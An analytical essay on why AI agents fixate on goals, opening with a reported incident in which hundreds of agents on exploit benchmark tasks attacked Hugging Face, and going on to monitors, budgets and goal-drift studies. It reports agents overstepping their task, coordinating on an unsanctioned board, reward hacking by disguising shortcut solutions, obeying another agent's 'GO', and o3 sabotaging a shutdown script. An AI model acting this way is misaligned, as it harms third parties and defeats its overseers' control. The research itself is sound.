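The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted on a false belief. Their tasks came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task identified a software flaw that the agent had to use to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the instructions made clear that the agent had to use that flaw and that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the flaw identified in the task.

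OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' unsanctioned message board, so the agents assigned to them seem to have driven the incident.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. So most of the roughly 500 board users that didn't join had probably stopped running or arrived too late, and relatively few refused. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which METR, following OpenAI, calls the "highly-persistent internal model".

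Early on, the agents found a shortcut that gave them the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by a shortcut. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make their solutions appear legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the work did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI.

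METR's interpretation that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer fits its sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. AI systems assigned these labels, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully.

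OpenAI instead says that one of the agents' main motives was to look up solutions online. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since METR also labeled 89 of the 100 agents as having some interest in solutions or past attempts.

### Fixation, reward hacking or both

OpenAI lists reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes, along with unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. The commitment rules help to separate the first two. When the agent that started the main message board asked others for ideas, it had already concluded that it could not attack its target using the flaw it had been given. If that attack had been its goal, a single-minded agent would have stopped. If its goal was a passing score, it had a reason to continue, since it might still fool the scorer. The agents mostly behaved as if their goal was a passing score,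 so reward hacking better explains their aim.

Reward hacking doesn't fully explain why the agents went on for so long. They already had the flag but couldn't see their scores, so they couldn't be sure that submitting it would work. Like the AI that keeps recounting its million paperclips, they could always find more to do.

The published reasoning also offers little support for explaining the agents' persistence as escalating commitment, in which people put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in. One agent considered running a risky experiment on the scorer, but abandoned the idea after estimating that the result would matter less than 5% of the time and that the experiment had a greater than 10% chance of ruining its own task. Other agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, and gave up large remaining budgets to get information for the other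 agents. An agent trying to justify its past effort would be less likely to give up its own task. However, METR selected these examples from an enormous amount of text with the help of AI systems, so they may not be typical.

In the terms of the Tileworld experiments, the agents were cautious about their plans and reconsidered their methods all the time. Hundreds of them left other projects within hours when the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising. But they were bold about their goal and rarely reconsidered whether to continue, even when they wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought the next step would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

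The incident doesn't meet every test for a self-absorbing goal. Each agent had a fixed budget that would eventually have ended its run, although some budgets lasted for days. Some agents also stopped working towards their original goal. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, which is closer to goal drift than to fixation. The message board probably also prolonged the activity, because an agent that had run out of ideas could always find a new assignment there.

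OpenAI later found that models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tasks when run with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. This suggests that their persistence depended partly on their setup. OpenAI also blames the lack of a safe way to abandon an impossible task, and plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping.

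To test whether agents persist because they are trying to score or because they are fixated on the task, researchers could give them impossible tasks and a way to earn full marks by correctly reporting the tasks as broken. If the agents made the report and stopped, their earlier persistence would have come mainly from trying to score. If they kept attacking the target after learning that they had full marks, fixation would be the better explanation.

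## Monitoring progress and revising goals

The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept changing their methods but rarely considered whether to continue. A monitor is a process, inside or outside the agent, that tracks progress and resource use and can interrupt the task so that the agent reconsiders it. The agent may then drop, suspend, re-rank or replace a goal based on the monitor's reports. A designer who relies on monitoring doesn't have to build the right penalties into the goal beforehand, but does need a way to tell when the task is no longer worth continuing.

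### From a measurement to a decision

Monitoring and revision take five steps.

1. Record: the monitor logs what the task has used and what it has produced.
2. Compare: it checks these figures against what the plan predicted.
3. Interrupt: if the difference is large enough, it pauses the task.
4. Diagnose: the agent looks for the cause of the difference.
5. Decide: the agent continues, suspends the goal, changes its priority or replaces it.

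Suppose the agent in the earlier example uses 80 units of computation an hour on the proof and 20 on the server's alarms, and expects to prove one lemma an hour. The monitor interrupts if the proof has used 160 units since the last lemma, or if the server's disk is more than 90% full.

| Time | What the monitor records | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 80 units used, one lemma proved | Normal progress | Continue |
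| 2:10 | Disk 93% full | A temporary file that the backup program will soon delete | Continue, after losing five minutes |
| 3:05 | 160 units used since the last lemma | The lemma is false | Replace it with a weaker lemma |
| 4:00 | Nothing unusual | A memory leak has begun to slow the server | Continue |
| 5:30 | Complaints from customers | The same memory leak | Suspend the proof and repair the server |

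The interruption at 2:10 is a false alarm. At 4:00 the monitor misses the leak because the slowdown hasn't crossed any threshold. A more sensitive monitor might catch such a leak three hours sooner but interrupt the proof with six more false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would take half an hour a day. If an hour of poor service is as bad as an hour of lost work, the extra sensitivity is worthwhile only when such leaks occur more than once every six days.

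Diagnosis is less reliable if the absorbed agent does it alone. At 3:05 the agent found a counterexample, which showed that the lemma was false. Without one, it could have kept concluding that the lemma was nearly proved and giving itself another 160 units. A designer could make each extension half as long as the one before, so that no lemma gets more than 320 units, or have a separate program make the diagnosis.

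### Goal reasoning

Some researchers build these steps into the agent itself. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes goal-driven autonomy, a model in which the planner produces a plan and the expected result of each action. The agent compares what it observes with what it expected and proposes an explanation for any discrepancy. It forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one, then chooses which of its pending goals to pursue.

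The same observation can call for different goals, depending on what explains it. If a temporary file has filled the disk, the agent can go back to its proof. If a faulty program is writing endless log files, the agent should stop the program, and if an intruder is copying data, the agent should probably disconnect the server.

Michael Cox's formal model, which Aha summarises, represents goal selection as a function of the current state *s* and the current goal *g*:

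β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′

Here *g*′ is the goal the agent pursues next, which may be the same one. The agent reaches it through a series of changes, such as deleting a goal or adding a subgoal:

*g*′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(*g*)) …)

With a nearly full disk as *s* and the proof as *g*, for example, *g*′ might be to free some space.

Goal-driven autonomy doesn't explicitly represent how an agent suspends a goal, or revises one whose plan no longer works. Aha's group therefore developed the Goal Lifecycle, which tracks each goal from formulation to completion. When something unexpected happens, the agent can continue, repair or replace its plan, or it can defer or drop the goal. A deferred proof goes back to an earlier stage of the cycle, so the agent can resume it after repairing the server.

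Aha notes that an agent doesn't need goal reasoning if its designer can specify the right goal for every situation, since the agent could then look it up. Goal reasoning is also less useful if a person is always available to steer the agent. Aha's group applied it to underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact for weeks.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) tested an agent called ARTUE and found that each of its components was necessary for its performance. This supports building in the whole sequence, including the explanation step. But an agent can perform well in a simulation and still be slow to abandon a goal, so the result is only indirect evidence about absorption.

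### Whether language models switch when they should

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability more directly by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The assigned goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool to know when to switch.

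The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 trading quarters, and the agent was scored on the 10 quarters that followed. One score measured how much less of its budget the agent put into low-emission stocks than in a baseline run without a profit phase. If it invested 80% in the baseline and 60% after the profit phase, it scored 0.2. The other score measured how many more high-emission stocks the agent still held at the end.

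Three of the four models did worse after longer profit phases, and GPT-4o mini went substantially wrong after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for its new investments in all 240 of its runs. But it scored 0.72 for the stocks it failed to sell in the hardest condition, which combined the longest profit phase with messages urging it to pursue profit. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "nearly perfect goal adherence" in the most difficult setting. The models generally changed what they bought more readily than they sold what they held, so a new goal may not free the resources that the old one tied up.

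The paper calls these failures goal drift, but in this part of the experiment the agents failed because they revised their goals too little. They kept pursuing an instrumental goal after it had served its purpose.

The agents' message history seems to have been the main cause of the failures. When the researchers erased it after the profit phase but kept the portfolio, performance no longer worsened with the length of that phase. Replacing the phase with an equally long run of one repeated token mostly had little effect, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain the failures. When the history instead showed the agent replying with nonsense, scores worsened as such replies increased, although most of the correlations with the original results weren't statistically significant. This fits the suspicion that the *BioBlue* models were imitating their own recent actions.

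A harness could therefore clear the history whenever the goal changes. Clearing it at other times may cause the agent to fall into loops. It worked in the trading simulation partly because the agent could still look up its portfolio. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may switch goals more reliably.

### Budgets, step limits and people

Most LLM agents already have a crude monitor, a cap on steps that the harness enforces. Suppose a developer runs an agent on 100 tasks. The agent would solve 40 in an average of 10 steps, 15 in an average of 30, and 5 in an average of 70, and would never solve the other 40.

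| Rule for stopping | Tasks solved | Total steps | Steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 20 steps | 40 | 1,600 | 40 |
| Stop at 40 steps | 55 | 2,650 | 48 |
| Stop at 100 steps | 60 | 5,200 | 87 |
| Stop at 100 steps, with a progress check at 40 | 59 | 3,010 | 51 |

The last row assumes that the check stops 36 of the 40 hopeless runs and one of the five slow successes. Such a check saves over 2,000 steps and loses one solved task. A check that stopped all five slow successes would be no better than a 40-step cap.

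Training Qwen3-8B to leave its loops similarly saved many steps but added few solved tasks. That result came from changing the agent, so it doesn't show how well an outside monitor would do.

Foster distinguishes a limit, which stops a program whatever it is doing, from a budget, which an agent takes into account as it plans. With 20 units left, an agent with a budget could write up the lemmas it has proved instead of starting one it can't finish. Foster also argues that limits should be enforced before resources are spent. A harness that estimates the cost of renting ten machines beforehand can block the rental, whereas one that checks the bill afterwards can only block the next purchase. But a budget that depends on the agent's judgement isn't enough, since some models in *SimulCost* kept searching despite being told that every attempt counted. It is safer to give the agent a budget and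 also have the harness enforce a limit.

Stopping an agent can also be harder than ending a program. Foster points out that an agent may start others that keep running after it stops, and that shutting it down can destroy what it has learned. If the agent saves its work regularly, it loses less when interrupted, so more false alarms from the monitor are acceptable.

A person can interrupt an agent only after noticing a problem, and an agent that runs continuously takes many actions between inspections. The trading experiment suggests that a monitor could help by asking the agent every hour to state its goal and alerting someone when the answer changes. When the researchers asked for the goal at the end of each run, the answers largely matched the agent's behaviour. GPT-4o mini named a drifted goal in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The check would be less reliable for an agent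 with a reason to hide its goal.

The agent also has to know whose messages can change its goal. Foster observes that a language model processes a web page or another agent's output with the same mechanism it uses for its owner's instructions. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent that had paused treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation. A sensible rule might let any alarm interrupt the proof but let only the owner cancel it, provided the harness checks who sent the message.

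### Goals that compete

A monitor is more useful if the agent has something better to do when it stops a task. Pei Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) argues for agents with several separately specified goals. According to Wang, a general-purpose system never has enough knowledge or computation to consider all its goals at each decision. Some goals will be precise and achievable, others vague and only partly achievable, and the system will often have to compromise between them.

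In Wang's reasoning system, NARS, time and memory spent on one goal leave less for the others, according to *The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's book on intelligence. The system continually discards low-priority goals and doesn't act on a new subgoal immediately. Suppose it is working on a proof while also watching a server, and switching off the alarm software would free processor time for the proof. NARS weighs the benefit to the proof against the harm to its monitoring duty, and pursues the subgoal only if its overall desirability is high.

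This gives Wang an answer to Omohundro. Wang agrees that an agent will very likely form a goal of acquiring resources, but he calls this "only half of the story" because the agent need not pursue that goal at all costs. He would let the goal form but prevent it from becoming dominant. Of the five premises behind the resource argument, he rejects the one that nothing else the agent values would outweigh the gain from acquiring resources.

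Other goals restrain a goal only if they have enough weight to compete with it. NARS rewards promising goals and penalises those that drain resources, but a proof that always leads to another lemma might look promising for a long time. Wang's design therefore depends on how the system judges progress.

It also permits what Wang calls goal alienation, in which a subgoal outlives the goal it was meant to serve. An agent might keep improving its proof-search program after it has proved the theorem, much as the trading agents kept seeking profit. A reader of the forum post about Wang's paper asked whether he thought it unavoidable or desirable for derived goals to conflict with the original ones. His book suggests that it is partly unavoidable, because a system with limited memory can't keep track of why it adopted every goal, and partly desirable, because an old subgoal may turn out to be useful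 for something else. Wang adds that people came to enjoy art and games in the same way. That may be true, but an owner who asked only for a proof has little reason to want an agent that pursues old subgoals for their own sake.

### An agent that gets tired

An agent with several goals could still prioritize the same one indefinitely. Muraven proposed that an agent should tire of any goal, including one that is going well. When the agent selects a goal, it suppresses the others so that they don't distract it. This suppression weakens over time, until another goal replaces the current one.

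*Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* lists four reasons for an agent to switch goals: it has reached its current goal, it is blocked or progressing too slowly, it notices an opportunity to pursue something important, or it is fatigued. Unlike the other reasons, fatigue doesn't require the agent to observe or diagnose anything, so it could still prompt a switch after the agent has stopped paying attention.

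Suppose the active goal has a strength of 10 and a rival has a strength of 12, but the agent suppresses the rival by half. If the suppression weakens by 10% at each step, the rival's effective strength after *n* steps is

12 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ)

The table compares this rival with one of strength 8, and with one that starts at 8 and gains 0.2 at each step because its urgency grows. A rival takes over once its effective strength exceeds 10.

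| Step | Suppression | Rival of strength 12 | Rival of strength 8 | Rival of strength 8 with growing urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 30% | 8.5 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 17% | 9.9 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 11 | 16% | 10.1 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 9% | Already active | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The stronger rival wins at step 11. The rival with a constant strength of 8 never wins, because removing all suppression would only bring it back to 8. Muraven says an agent may turn to a lower-priority goal simply because it has been suppressing that goal. In this model, weakening suppression isn't enough to cause that switch. The neglected goal has to become more urgent, or the active goal has to lose strength.

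Addison's *la VIDA* describes a goal-reasoning agent whose goals become more urgent while it neglects them. A goal's urgency rises by a fraction of its current value for each cycle since the agent last pursued the goal, and resets to zero when the agent selects it. Taken literally, this rule would leave urgency stuck at zero after a reset, so a working version needs a small nonzero starting amount. Addison also caps urgency at 5, so a sufficiently strong goal could still keep a neglected one waiting forever. In Addison's tests, the agent pursued more useful goals with its motivation system than without it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of urgency because the system has many parts.

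Muraven accepts that an agent with conflicting goals will tend to get distracted and give up, and may be less efficient. He also suggests that an important goal or an external reward could let the agent ignore its fatigue for a while. This would be useful in an emergency, but it would make fatigue a weaker safeguard against the goals most likely to absorb an agent.

The psychology behind the proposal is in doubt. Muraven relies on research into ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a time. Two replications each found an average effect close to zero. Martin Hagger, who had led an earlier study that Muraven cites as evidence of fatigue, reported one with colleagues in 2016, covering more than 2,000 participants at 23 laboratories. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported the other in 2021, covering about 3,500 participants at 36 laboratories.

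A designer can still program an agent to tire, whether or not people do. The failed replications mainly weaken Muraven's argument that the design is likely to work because it already works in humans. People do stop eventually, but hunger, boredom or a better opportunity could explain that without any loss of self-control. The proposal therefore needs testing on agents, for example by comparing fatigue with a timer that makes the agent review its goals every hour. The timer would be easier to build and predict, so it would be preferable if it worked as well.

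### Why an agent might resist revision

These designs assume that an agent will allow its goals to change. Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all self-improving systems would instead protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed some exceptions. An agent has a reason to do this if it judges a proposed change by its current goal. Suppose an agent that values only a proof has a 60% chance of finishing it, but would have a 10% chance if someone gave it the goal of watching the server instead. The agent would judge the change to be worse, even if it would be content afterwards. It would then have a reason to disable the monitor if doing so would prevent the change.

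The argument for goal preservation applies to final goals. An agent has no reason to protect an instrumental goal that has stopped being useful. If the agent works on the proof and watches the server only because its owner wants both, suspending the proof to clear a full disk serves its final goal. Goal reasoning and goal preservation are therefore compatible as long as the agent revises only its instrumental goals. But if the designer made a mistake in the final goal, the agent has a reason to protect that goal when people most need to change it.

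Muraven's design has a similar problem. He expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail, because the agent's behaviour depends on how its goals interact. He considers this resistance to change a strength, but it would be a serious weakness if one of the goals turned out to be harmful.

There is some evidence of language models resisting interruption. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown made the sabotage less common but didn't eliminate it. The model may have been protecting its goal, but training that rewards solving problems could also have taught it to get around obstacles without reasoning about its future.

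### Why easy revision leads to drift

An agent that changes its goal too readily can abandon a task it should have finished. In another part of the trading experiment, Arike and colleagues gave agents a single goal, then sent them news and emails that favoured a different one without instructing them to switch. After 30 quarters, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents with a plain prompt to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those with a plain prompt to minimise emissions. Messages worked better when they appealed to the model's helpfulness, for example by describing the needs of pension funds, than when they bluntly demanded a change.

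Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models scoring above 0.9, although it had been the most reliable at returning to its original goal after a profit phase. The two results aren't directly comparable because all the agents in the switching tests had a more emphatic prompt. The score treats every departure as drift, even though a fund manager might reasonably respond to complaints from the fund's own stakeholders.

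The emphatic prompt told the agent that it had "one and only" one goal and should ignore the competing consideration completely. It reduced drift significantly in every case. Such an instruction helps when the competing messages are a distraction, but it could also lead an agent to ignore an alarm.

Herd, Read and colleagues argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that such tradeoffs are common. They describe four ways an agent's effective goals can change, and conclude that the measures against some of these changes make others worse.

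| Kind of change | Example | Possible remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | An agent comes to value money for its own sake | Fix the goals permanently | The goals may take on a new meaning as the agent learns |
| Representation drift | An agent's idea of "pets" expands to include cows | Let many related concepts carry value, as people seem to | New goals can form by association, so motivation drift returns |
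| Motivation hacking | An agent edits its own reward system | Judge each action by its predicted effects on the world, using the current goals | This takes far more computation and relies on fixed goals |
| Representation hacking | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of caring for real ones | The remedy for motivation hacking doesn't cover this | The agent's goals only seem to succeed |

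Representation drift can defeat a fixed goal. Suppose a designer permanently gives an agent the goal of keeping customers happy. The agent may start by repairing the server promptly, then learn more about happiness and decide that a drug would work better, even though the wording of the goal never changes. Herd and colleagues note that an instruction to check with a person before doing anything objectionable has the same weakness, because the agent has to interpret "objectionable".

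One proposed compromise for motivation hacking is for an agent to use quick, learned estimates of reward to decide what to think about, but to evaluate its actions more carefully. In the proof example, this would make it harder for the agent to edit its own goal. It wouldn't do much about the inward form of absorption, because the agent would still use the quick estimates to decide how long to think about the proof.

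Herd and colleagues support their claims with reasoning and comparisons to people, not experiments, so they haven't shown how large each tradeoff is. The drawbacks differ in how much they matter for absorption. A designer who only needs an agent to stop work on a proof can let it revise that task freely while keeping its broader goals fixed. The meaning of those broader goals also has less time to change during a short task.

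### Limiting the speed of change

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) accepts that goals will change and proposes controlling this with metagoals, which are goals about how an agent's other goals may change. He doubts that fixed components, guardrails or a second AI acting as a guardian would restrain a system with human-level abilities, since it could work around them or persuade someone to remove them.

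Goertzel suggests combining two kinds of metagoal, one that keeps the agent's top-level goals stable and one that lets them change gradually. The agent would let its goals evolve slowly when this seems feasible, hold them steady when the situation is too uncertain, and allow faster change in special circumstances, such as those involving its survival or growth. The last rule needs particular care, because an agent seeking more resources could describe almost any expansion as growth.

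Part of his mathematics relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be one round of self-modification and *d* the distance between two versions of the agent. *F* is a contraction if, for some *c* less than 1,

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

Repeated revisions then bring the agent ever closer to a single stable version. For example, suppose an agent uses 90% of its computation on the proof, and each revision moves this share a fifth of the way towards 50%. The share falls to 82%, then to about 76%, and eventually settles at 50%.

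An agent that started at 10% would also end up at 50%. The theorem guarantees that the agent settles, but where it settles depends on the revision rule, not its original goals. A designer who wants to preserve those goals has to build them into the rule. Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions over an agent's states, and calls his proofs rough sketches that need more rigor.

Limiting how fast a goal can change doesn't limit how far it can change. An agent that may shift only one percentage point of its computation a day can still go from 60% on the proof to 99% in 39 days. The delay gives people time to step in, but a monitor that compares each day with the day before will never record a change of more than one point. The monitor should compare the current split with the one the owner approved.
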